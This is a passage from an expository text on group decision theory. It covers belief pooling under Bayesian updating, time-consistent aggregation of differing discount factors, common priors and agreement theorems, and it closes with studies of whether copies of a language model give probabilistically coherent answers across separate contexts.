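The pair averages the men's utilities, so a win for the first is worth 0.5 and a win for the second is worth −2. Under linear pooling, the pair initially thinks the first man is five times as likely as the second to be stronger. If it learned that there was no better weapon, Bayes' rule would make these chances 5/6 and 1/6, and the duel would be worth about +0.08. The pair should therefore plan to fight in that case. But when the men learn that there is no better weapon, each updates and the pair averages their probabilities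 again. It now gives the first man only a 72% chance of being stronger, values the duel at −0.19 and calls it off.

The two answers differ because the first man gave the news a 90% chance and the second gave it 30%. Applying Bayes' rule to the average of their original beliefs therefore gives the first man's updated belief three times the weight of the second's. Updating each man's belief separately and then averaging the results equally leaves out this difference.

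Linear pooling therefore causes no trouble if all the members gave the news the same probability. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) proves this and gives an example in which three people each see a 70% chance that population ageing is straining health care and pensions. They give chances of 60%, 50% and 30% that the strain is real and the country also needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the strain is real, their probabilities for needing the policies become 86%, 71% and 43%, which average 67%. Averaging first gives a 47% chance that both are true, and dividing that by 70% also gives 67%. But a group can rely on this only if its members agree in advance on the chance of everything they might learn.

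### The rule that survives shared news

Dietrich's theorem identifies the rules that work without such agreement. It assumes that the members and the group all maximize expected utility, and that learning changes the members' beliefs but not their utilities. The rule for forming the group's preferences must meet three conditions:

- **Dynamic rationality.** When all the members learn that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
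- **Minimal Pareto.** If the members assign the same probability to every event, the group is indifferent between any two acts when all of them are.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in the members' preferences don't make the group's preferences jump.

The rule must also cover every combination of beliefs for which there is at least one state that all the members consider possible. If there are three or more states, exactly one family of rules qualifies, which Dietrich calls linear-geometric. The group adds up its members' weighted utilities and pools their beliefs geometrically, raising each member's probabilities to a power that serves as the weight on that member's beliefs. These weights are nonnegative, add up to one, and can differ from the weights on utilities.

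Geometric pooling works because the group's ratio between the probabilities of two states depends only on the members' ratios for those states. Bayes' rule doesn't change these ratios as long as both states remain possible. The first gentleman thinks he is 17 times as likely as his opponent to be the stronger, and the second thinks the two are equally likely. With equal weights, the pair's ratio is √17, or about 4.1, both before and after the news. Under linear pooling, it falls from 5 to 2.6.

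The main steps of Dietrich's proof show why other rules fail.

1. Suppose everyone learns that one of two states, s or t, is the true one. All that remains of each member's beliefs is the ratio between s and t. Since the news must not change the group's ratio, that ratio can depend only on the members' ratios.
2. Bring in a third state, r. The ratio of s to r is the ratio of s to t times the ratio of t to r, for the members and for the group. So the function that turns the members' ratios into the group's must turn products into products.
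3. The only continuous functions that do this raise each member's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results.
4. If all the members have the same beliefs, minimal Pareto requires the group to adopt them, so the powers add up to one. Continuity rules out negative powers.

The second step needs a third state, so the theorem does not cover groups that distinguish only two. With two states, any informative news rules out one and makes everyone certain of the other, so linear pooling also agrees with Bayes' rule.

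The theorem covers only rules that calculate the group's beliefs from the members' current beliefs. A group that also remembers its members' past forecasts can use linear pooling and still obey Bayes' rule, if its weights shift as they did in the market of Kelly bettors. Members who have predicted well then gain weight, which doesn't happen under geometric pooling with fixed weights. A designer with reliable records of past forecasts may therefore prefer linear pooling with shifting weights.

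### Vetoes, hints and overruled agreements

Under geometric pooling, any member with positive weight can rule out a state for the whole group by giving it zero probability. If the first gentleman were certain that his opponent had no better weapon, the pair would be certain too, even though the second man gives it a 70% chance. Very small probabilities have a similar effect. If one member gives an event a chance of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it 50%, geometric pooling with equal weights makes it about 1%, while averaging makes it about 25%.

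If the members' vetoes cover every state, the rule gives no answer. Dietrich shows in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019) that, under mild conditions, a rule that covers such cases can update correctly on shared news only if it takes the group's beliefs from one member.

But the veto also lets geometric pooling use what only one member learns, provided every member has positive weight. If only the first gentleman learns that there is no better weapon, he gives that state probability zero, so the pair does too, and the ratio of the pair's probabilities for the other two states is still √17. These are the beliefs the pair would have if both men had heard the news. Alice and Bob would also get the right answer about their card, because she gives black probability zero and he gives red probability zero, which leaves only the joker.

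It fails when a member privately receives a hint that falls outside the list of states. Suppose two people pool their beliefs about rain with equal weights, and a radio forecast should multiply the odds of rain by 4. If both hear it, the pair's odds are multiplied by √4 × √4 = 4, as they should be, but if only one hears it, they are multiplied by only √4 = 2. The pair could instead give each person a weight of one, which means multiplying their probabilities. A forecast that only one person hears would then multiply the odds by the correct 4, but one that both hear would multiply them by 16.

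Dietrich proves that no rule handles both shared and private hints correctly. A group could avoid the problem by including the forecast in its list of states, so that hearing it would be an ordinary event. But a real committee can't vote on the probability of everything its members might hear.

Geometric pooling can also overrule the members when they agree. Both gentlemen want the duel before the news, but the pair rejects it under either pooling rule. That agreement is spurious, unlike the agreement in the following example. Two farmers both think there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. One gives morning rain a 40% chance and afternoon rain a 10% chance, and the other gives the reverse. With equal weights, geometric pooling gives morning rain and afternoon rain a 22% chance each, or 44% in total. If a ticket that pays a dollar for rain costs 48 cents, both farmers want their joint fund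 to buy it, but it is a bad buy at the pooled probability because it is worth only 44 cents.

If the farmers had listed only "rain" and "no rain", their pooled probability would have been 50%. Linear pooling gives 50% with either list. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities often change when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling isn't fully stable in practice either. Still, a group that uses geometric pooling must fix its list of states before it starts. Dietrich also conjectures that no rule can satisfy both Bayes' rule and Gilboa and colleagues' Pareto condition unless it takes the group's beliefs from a single member.

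### Members who differ in patience

A group can reverse its plans even if nobody learns anything. A yearly discount factor is the value today of one unit of utility a year from now. Suppose Nadia's is 0.9 and Tom's is 0.5, and they choose between benefits they will enjoy together and equally.

| Value today | Nadia | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 in a year | 12.6 | 7 | 19.6 |
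| 10 in year ten | 3.49 | 0.01 | 3.50 |
| 14 in year eleven | 4.39 | 0.01 | 4.40 |

With equal weights, the couple takes 10 now over 14 in a year. It also plans to pass up 10 in year ten for 14 in year eleven. But if it adds with equal weights again when year ten comes, it takes the 10. Neither partner has changed their mind, since Nadia always wanted to wait and Tom never did.

The couple can avoid the reversal by setting its weights at the start and always discounting benefits back to that date. Each year then multiplies Nadia's weight by 0.9 and Tom's by 0.5. By year ten, her weight is about 357 times his, and the couple waits as planned. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove that a group that adds up its members' discounted utilities can keep to its plans only if the weights change in this way. These weights always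 move towards the more patient member, whereas weights that shift with evidence can move towards either.

The shift is faster when the members differ more in patience. With yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.93, the more patient member's relative weight grows by about 24% in ten years. A committee that plans a few years ahead may hardly notice this, but a fund meant to last a century would end up following its most patient member.

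The couple might instead use a single discount factor of 0.7, the average of the two. It would then never reverse a plan, but it could make choices that both partners oppose. Suppose it can gain 48 now and 100 in two years by giving up 140 next year. The trade is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 to Nadia and 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 to Tom. With a factor of 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the couple refuses it.

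Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) contains a general theorem of this kind. If a group respects unanimity and is time consistent, its discount factor must equal one member's. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator.

However, Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two requirements that Millner and Heal separate. Stationarity means that delaying two options equally doesn't change how the group ranks them today, and time invariance means that the group judges the future in the same way at every date. Together they imply that the group keeps to its plans, but a group can keep to its plans without meeting either, as Nadia and Tom do when they fix their weights at the start. Under the theorem, a group like theirs can therefore keep to its plans or judge the future in the same way at every date, but not both.

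Millner and Heal think a fixed group should usually keep its plans. They imagine equally rich twins, one impatient and one patient, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent much more of her share. A planner who treats every date alike would split what remains of the fortune equally, taking some of the patient twin's savings. Most people would find that unfair, because the impatient twin has already had her enjoyment. The shifting weights reflect this, since they lead to the same choices as constant weights on each twin's total utility since the inheritance.

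In a country that extracts oil over several generations, by contrast, the people who decide in fifty years may not be the people who agreed to today's plan, so they will probably weigh their own opinions afresh. Millner and Heal consider time invariance a more realistic description of such groups, though not necessarily a better ideal.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In Jackson and Yariv's example from the 2011 version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on changes to what everyone will consume over three years.

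| Change in years one, two and three | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A: +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Plan B: +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

One majority prefers A to no change, a second prefers B to A, and a third prefers no change to B. The voter with the median discount factor doesn't decide the outcome.

### An experiment with tokens

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose for others who differ in patience. Sixty participants at UCLA acted as planners for groups of three. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for three dates, so nobody had to wait for money. The experimenters controlled each group member's patience through a discount factor, which determined how much cash the later tokens were worth to that member.

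In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whatever the planner chose. In the first choice, an early payment of 105 tokens was worth 105 to each of the first two members, a total of 210, while 160 tokens one date later were worth 32 and 144, a total of 176. The second choice delayed both payments by one date, so the earlier one was worth 21 and 95, a total of 116, and the later one was worth 6 and 130, a total of 136. More than a third of the planners chose the option with the higher total both times, switching from the earlier payment to the later one.

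Across all such pairs, three quarters of the planners were present-biased, meaning they became more patient when both options moved into the future. Only one of the 60 planners was time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total payoff, and the rest also tried to limit inequality.

Millner and Heal object that the experiment tested stationarity rather than whether planners abandon their plans. A planner who makes these choices might still carry out the plan when the later date arrives. To find out, an experimenter would have to pay out the first period of the chosen plan and then ask the planner to choose again.

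Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending in which Abi Adams and colleagues strongly rejected the model of a household with one discount factor and fixed weights. The data often fitted a model in which members have different discount factors and the weights shift towards the more patient members. Many households may therefore keep to plans that take both partners' preferences into account, though we can't tell from spending data alone whether they set their weights deliberately.

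### An agent that always starts work tomorrow

The same problem affects artificial agents that pursue several objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values.

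| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays once and plans to work from the next step on. But at the next step it faces the same calculation, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such objectives avoids this if it also satisfies Pareto indifference and expected utility. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with weights wᵢ. Delaying everything by one step multiplies each objective's term by its own discount factor γᵢ, but multiplies the combined value by a single factor γ. The two results are always equal only if wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ for every objective, so all objectives with nonzero weight must have the same discount factor.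 The proof that members with different beliefs can't share one probability function ends with a similar equation.

The agent can avoid this problem by letting its weights depend on its history. After one step, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Always working is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. Its combined reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on earlier events as well as the current state and action. To keep track of the weights, the agent only needs to store one extra number per objective, rather than its whole history.

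The drawback is that the preferences at the first step then control everything that follows. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent blends its inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In a simulated example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. If it keeps 90% of the inherited weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This schedule is worth 3.105 by the first step's preferences, compared with 3.200 for keeping to the original plan and 2.635 for using only fresh weights.

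Historical discounting may suit an agent that serves one generation after another. It is harder to justify to a fixed group like the twins, because the fresh weights take away part of what the patient member saved for.

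## Finding out whether members share a prior

Some disagreements about probabilities disappear once people share their evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gives the example of two people who start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The first then gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other their results, both settle on 1/2, so Harsanyi's case of members with the same beliefs applies to them again.

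Suppose instead that the second person had started out as confident of heads as someone who had already seen eight heads in a row. Once both know about the one head and the one tail, the first gives heads a 50% chance and the second gives it 83%. More tosses would bring their estimates closer, but they have no more evidence to share. If they must decide now, the impossibility theorems for members with different beliefs apply to them.

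### What a common prior is

Vera and Hugo each run a private test on an oil field, and each test comes out good or bad. There are four possible states, one for each pair of results. Vera knows only her own result, so she can't tell apart the two states in which her test is good, or the two in which it is bad. Her information partition is this grouping of the states into two pairs. Hugo's partition groups the states by his result instead.

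Suppose that each of them, whatever their own result, thinks there is an 80% chance that the other's matches it. One probability function accounts for all these beliefs:

| | Hugo's test good | Hugo's test bad |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's test good | 40% | 10% |
| Vera's test bad | 10% | 40% |

If Vera's test is good, only the first row applies, and its odds of 40 to 10 give an 80% chance that Hugo's test is good too. The other three cases work the same way.

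*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) defines a prior for a person as any probability function that gives that person's actual beliefs when updated on each set in their partition. A person has many such priors. Vera's current beliefs, for example, don't determine how likely she once thought a good result was. A common prior is a probability function that is a prior for every member.

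Now one belief is different. After a bad result, Vera thinks Hugo's result is equally likely to be good or bad. The probabilities in the first row of the table are a and b, and those in the second are c and d. Vera's beliefs require a = 4b and c = d, and Hugo's require a = 4c and d = 4b. Together, a = 4b, d = 4b and c = d make a equal to c, but a = 4c makes a four times as large as c. No probability function satisfies all four equations, so Vera and Hugo have no common prior.

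Hellman and Samet prove in *How Common Are Common Priors?* that if the partitions don't split the states into separate common-knowledge groups, the partitions determine whether every combination of beliefs has a common prior or only exceptional ones do. With Vera and Hugo's partitions, only exceptional combinations do. But if at least one test had to be good, only three states would remain, and any beliefs they held would fit a common prior.

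### Why people with a common prior can't agree to disagree

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Vera gives the event probability q and Hugo gives it r.

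1. Let P be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and doesn't cut through any set in either person's partition. What is common knowledge holds everywhere in P.
2. P is made up of sets from Vera's partition, and she gives the event probability q in each of them. The common prior's probability for the event given P is an average of these, so it is q.
3. P is also made up of sets from Hugo's partition, so by the same argument this probability is r. Therefore q = r.

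Two people who share a prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states, and the event occurs in states 1 and 4. Suppose Vera can tell only whether the state is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4), and Hugo can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Vera gives the event probability 1/2 and Hugo gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's number, but Hugo thinks the state might be 3, in which case Vera wouldn't know Hugo's number.

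Hugo and Vera can remove the disagreement by talking. When Hugo announces 1/3, both know that the state isn't 4. Vera then says she still thinks 1/2. In state 3 she would now be certain that the event hadn't occurred, so Hugo can rule out that state too. He then raises his probability to 1/2.

*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four unstated assumptions behind the theorem, including that it is common knowledge which function is the common prior and that everyone updates it by Bayes' rule. Natural ways of weakening any of the four allow people with a common prior to keep disagreeing openly.

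### Why private information doesn't lead to trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove that under some conditions nobody will take the other side of a bet based on private information, such as a grain trader's private report on the crop. The traders must be risk-averse, must already have made every trade that their original beliefs made worthwhile, and must agree on how likely each piece of information is given each outcome. If it is then common knowledge that a further trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody gains from it, and strictly risk-averse traders don't trade at all.

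Milgrom and Stokey give a numerical example, which we can put in terms of a good or bad harvest. Two traders start with the same probabilities, and a crop report has five possible values.

| Report | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The first trader learns only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the report. The second learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. They can bet a dollar at even odds, and the first wins if the harvest is good. Suppose the report is 3. The first trader knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest 67% likely. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest 67% likely, so both want to bet.

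But each should also consider when the other would accept. If the report were 1, the second trader would know this and refuse, since a good harvest would be 80% likely. So if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the report must be 2, and a bad harvest is 75% likely. The first trader should therefore refuse on seeing "1 or 2", and by similar reasoning the second should refuse on seeing "4 or 5". The bet can then go ahead only if the report is 3. In that case the chances are even, so anyone slightly averse to risk will decline.

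The theorem allows the traders to have different priors about the harvest itself, because they will already have bet on that difference. So if the members of a group don't trade when news arrives, we can't conclude that they share a prior.

### The betting test

A better test starts before anyone has bet. In Samet's version, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet, with payoffs that add up to zero, from which every member expects to gain in every state. This assumes that members care only about their expected winnings, which is reasonable for small stakes.

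Vera and Hugo fail this test after Vera's beliefs change. The table gives Vera's winnings in dollars from one possible bet, and Hugo's are the same amounts with opposite signs.

| | Hugo's test good | Hugo's test bad |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's test good | −10 | +60 |
| Vera's test bad | +30 | −20 |

Vera expects to gain 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 60 = 4 dollars if her test is good and 5 if it is bad. Hugo expects to gain 2 dollars if his is good and 4 if it is bad. Both want the bet whatever their results, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to bet. This test for a shared prior detects a conflict that would be easy to miss, since after a good result Vera agrees with Hugo that there is an 80% chance that their results match.

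Before the change, nobody could have designed such a bet. Under the common prior, Vera's expected gain before the tests is an average of her expected gains after a good and a bad result. If both of those were positive, the average would be too, and the same goes for Hugo. But one person's gain is the other's loss, so the two averages add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

Conversely, if Vera and Hugo have no prior in common, there is a bet that both want. Vera's possible priors form a line segment between her beliefs after a good result and her beliefs after a bad one, and Hugo's form another. If the segments don't meet, some plane separates them, and its coefficients are the payoffs of such a bet. Samet extends this argument to any number of members.

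Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, traces the result to his 1991 thesis and to earlier work by Nau and McCardle that implied it. Yossi Feinberg found it independently. With infinitely many states, the converse also requires compactness, and Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, gives an example showing that the converse can fail without it.

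Members can pass the test for a shared prior even if their beliefs were never identical. Vera might once have given her own test a 90% chance of a good result when Hugo gave it 50%, and this wouldn't affect any of the beliefs being checked. The difference is harmless for a group that decides after its members have their private information, because they will have the same beliefs once they share what they know.

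The bets people actually make are harder to draw conclusions from. Vera and Hugo's bet depends on their private results, and either could lie about their own. Morris shows that if members can bet only on public outcomes and their own information, the absence of acceptable bets establishes only a condition weaker than a common prior.

A record of forecasts can also reveal that two people don't share a prior. Suppose two forecasters each give rain either a 90% or a 10% chance every day, and a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. Each day, an outsider sells a ticket for 90 cents to each forecaster who says 90% and buys one for 10 cents from each who says 10%. When the forecasters disagree, the outsider makes 80 cents whatever the weather. When they agree, the outsider loses at most 20 cents. The outsider is sure to profit overall if the forecasters disagree on more than a fifth of days.

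With a common prior they wouldn't disagree that often. Each would expect to lean the wrong way on 10% of days, and exactly one of them is doing so whenever they disagree, so they would expect to disagree on at most 20% of days. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* that a no-trade condition determines exactly which patterns of forecasts fit a common prior for events with two outcomes. Morris extends this to more outcomes.

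### Must rational people share a prior?

Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that the agreement theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree. But he didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant information.

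In a 1995 survey, *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both from the same preferences. A common answer is that economists could explain anything if they could choose each person's prior freely. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds this unconvincing because letting utilities vary is no less arbitrary. He also points out that the right probability for a social event, such as a bank run, depends on what other people believe, so a rule for choosing rational priors would help only those who expect everyone else to follow it.

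Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that it is unclear what the common prior assumption means. If the members went through a stage before they had any private information, their priors were actual beliefs, but nothing guarantees that these were the same. If there was no such stage, the prior is only a way of describing their current beliefs. Aumann replied that the stage can be hypothetical. If people with the same information always assign the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, a common prior follows. As Hédoin says, this will hardly persuade anyone who doubts the assumption, because the premise that the same information leads to the same probabilities is more or less the assumption itself.

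The betting test answers Gul's question about what the common prior assumption means, since it refers only to current beliefs. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) also characterizes the assumption for cases without an earlier stage. But defining the assumption clearly doesn't give anyone a reason to share a prior.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue for a common prior by considering where priors come from. Aaronson (2005) retells their argument in *The Complexity of Agreement*. If two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, perhaps their teachers or their friends. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the apparent difference in priors is really a difference in experience. If we trace the causes back far enough, the only one left might be their genes, and someone who knows that other genes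 would have given them the opposite opinion has little reason to trust their own. Hanson later argued that people who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

This argument is a good reason for Nadia and Tom to be less sure of themselves, but it doesn't establish which prior they should adopt instead. People can also accept it and still believe that their own upbringing made them better judges. The argument is less needed when members share an origin, as copies of one AI model do.

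### How long agreement takes

Aaronson proved that people with a common prior can roughly agree without an impractically long conversation, though he had expected to find the opposite. Suppose Vera and Hugo want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the chance that the field is profitable, and take turns announcing their current estimates. On the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough for them to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

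1. Hugo's next estimate takes Vera's announcement into account. Averaged over everything else he might know, it equals the estimate she announced.
2. The average square of his new estimate is therefore the average square of hers plus the average squared gap between the two.
3. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by at least δε². It can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

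When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit for two people is 1,000 messages, whether they know ten relevant facts or ten million. Restricting each message to two bits raises the limit by at most a constant factor. For N people in a network where a message can reach anyone in at most d steps, the limit is of order Nd²/(δε²).

The first step is unlike most human conversations. In Aaronson's example, Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice says 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect her announcement to move Bob's estimate to 90% on average. People who expect their reply to move the other person's estimate by only a few points aren't treating each other as Bayesians with a common prior.

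Calculating the estimates may be much harder than communicating them. Aaronson gives a procedure for people with limited computing power. Its running time doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes the procedure far too slow to use.

People can agree on a probability without having pooled what they know, as in the joker example, and exchanging probabilities doesn't always solve this. Suppose Vera and Hugo each flip a fair coin, see only their own result, and estimate the probability that the two results match. Both say 50%, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate, although together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology (2024)* lists as an open question when the estimate people agree on is approximately correct.

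Without a common prior, the bounds are much worse. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree about M tasks with at most D possible states each. The upper bound on the number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one task and two agents, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε and δ at 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but D, the number of states, is over a billion for a task described by 30 yes-or-no features. Nayebi also proves a lower bound implying that no protocol can avoid the overhead when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns.

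In this model, messages help by ruling out states the agents considered possible. They can't help Nadia and Tom, who have already told each other everything they know about an upcoming match.

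## Whether AI instances with the same weights share beliefs

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The model uses them to turn a context, which is all the text it has to work from, into a probability for each possible next word. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context. Instances with the same weights apply the same function, so apart from random sampling, they can answer a question differently only if their contexts differ. One could therefore compare the weights to a common prior and the contexts to private information, though the comparison may not hold.

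Suppose a shop uses two instances of one model to predict whether a delivery will arrive by Friday. The records instance has the carrier's record, which is good, and the weather instance has a forecast of a storm. The table gives the model's probability that the delivery is on time for each pair of record and forecast. Under the model, all the pairs are equally likely.

| | Clear forecast | Storm forecast |
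|---|---|---|
| Good record | 90% | 60% |
| Poor record | 60% | 20% |

The records instance averages the first row and answers 75%, while the weather instance averages the second column and answers 40%. Once they each have both documents, they both answer 60%, and the shop's instances form a group with shared beliefs.

### What identical weights leave open

Identical weights guarantee only that the same context leads to the same chances of each answer. For the weights to act as a prior, the answers to different contexts must also fit together, so that every answer is a conditional probability of one joint distribution. (A language model does define a joint distribution over texts, but the chance that it writes "60%" is not the chance that the delivery arrives.)

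Suppose the weather instance answers 50% instead of 40%, and the rest of the model's answers stay the same. A bookmaker sells the instance a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the delivery is on time. The bookmaker then shows it the carrier's record and buys the ticket back, for 60 cents if the record is good and 20 cents if it is poor. The bookmaker loses 10 cents if the record is good and gains 30 if it is poor. If the bookmaker has also bet 20 cents at even odds that the record is good, the profit is 10 cents either way, so no prior fits these answers even though the weights never changed.

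All this assumes that a model's answers express something like a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number per case could predict a model's behaviour. Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers ranked the other answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The best models' stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power, so asking a capable model for a probability is a reasonable way to measure its belief.

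### Answers that change without new information

Early tests found that language models were poor Bayesians. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models the results of 50 simulated tosses of a biased coin and let them continue the sequence. A model's own continuation contains no evidence about the coin, so its probability of heads should, on average, be the same for the next toss as for a much later one. This is the martingale property, and a model that violates it may also make predictions that depend on the order in which it fills in missing data. Most of the models, which included Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly satisfied the property over 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses.

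*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to models that reason about a question. It checks whether a model's starting probability predicts the direction of its update, which cannot happen if the model is Bayesian.

Newer models update their beliefs much better if they can reason before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein, gave models the exact probabilities, and asked them to identify a protein from up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all the models they tested gave answers far from those Bayes' rule implies. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B did as well as an exact Bayesian calculation.

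That shows coherence within one context. A group of instances has several contexts, and the results across contexts are worse. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked logically related questions in separate queries. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of pairs that asked about an event and its negation, and on 56% of pairs that asked the same thing in different words.

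Filbry and colleagues compared the two settings using 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, a bookmaker could have guaranteed a profit in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, this fell to 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have nothing that carries their answers from one conversation to the next.

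Counting failures doesn't measure their size. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. The study asked 15 models about a stock's return on the next day, putting each of 14 related questions in a separate session. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". Anyone who sells the model a $1 ticket on the combined event and buys from it a $1 ticket on each separate event gains 3.34 cents whatever happens, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

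The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer models aren't always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, which came out in August 2025, was more coherent than later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes to GPT-OSS-120B's questions. Most, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made its answers less coherent. The largest effects, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and one giving an amateur's gut feeling of 70%. Random sampling was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking all 14 questions in one query almost eliminated it.

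*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) most directly tests the condition in the delivery example. Each item gave a model records, such as an inspection log, that bore on a hidden fact, such as which part had failed. In separate calls, the model gave the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden fact, and the probability of the event given each fact. The event's probability should equal the average of its probabilities given each fact, weighted by how probable the model said each fact was.

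GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed this average by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other five models missed by more, and Claude Haiku 5.5's gap was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. All seven were nearly coherent on invented problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words.

Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps of the same average size. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps varied about as much, but often around values other than zero, so averaging wouldn't remove them.

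Other changes to the prompt vary widely in their effects. In *OptimismBench* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model, one sentence of positive context raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and one negative sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Some of this shift may be legitimate, since an encouraging sentence can be evidence. Personas seem to matter less. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compared 16 personas and found that giving a model the persona of a negatively described student lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.3 percentage points on average.

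Smolin and Wilder presented models with the same decision framed as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. The differences largely disappeared for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail.

### Sampling, memory and further training

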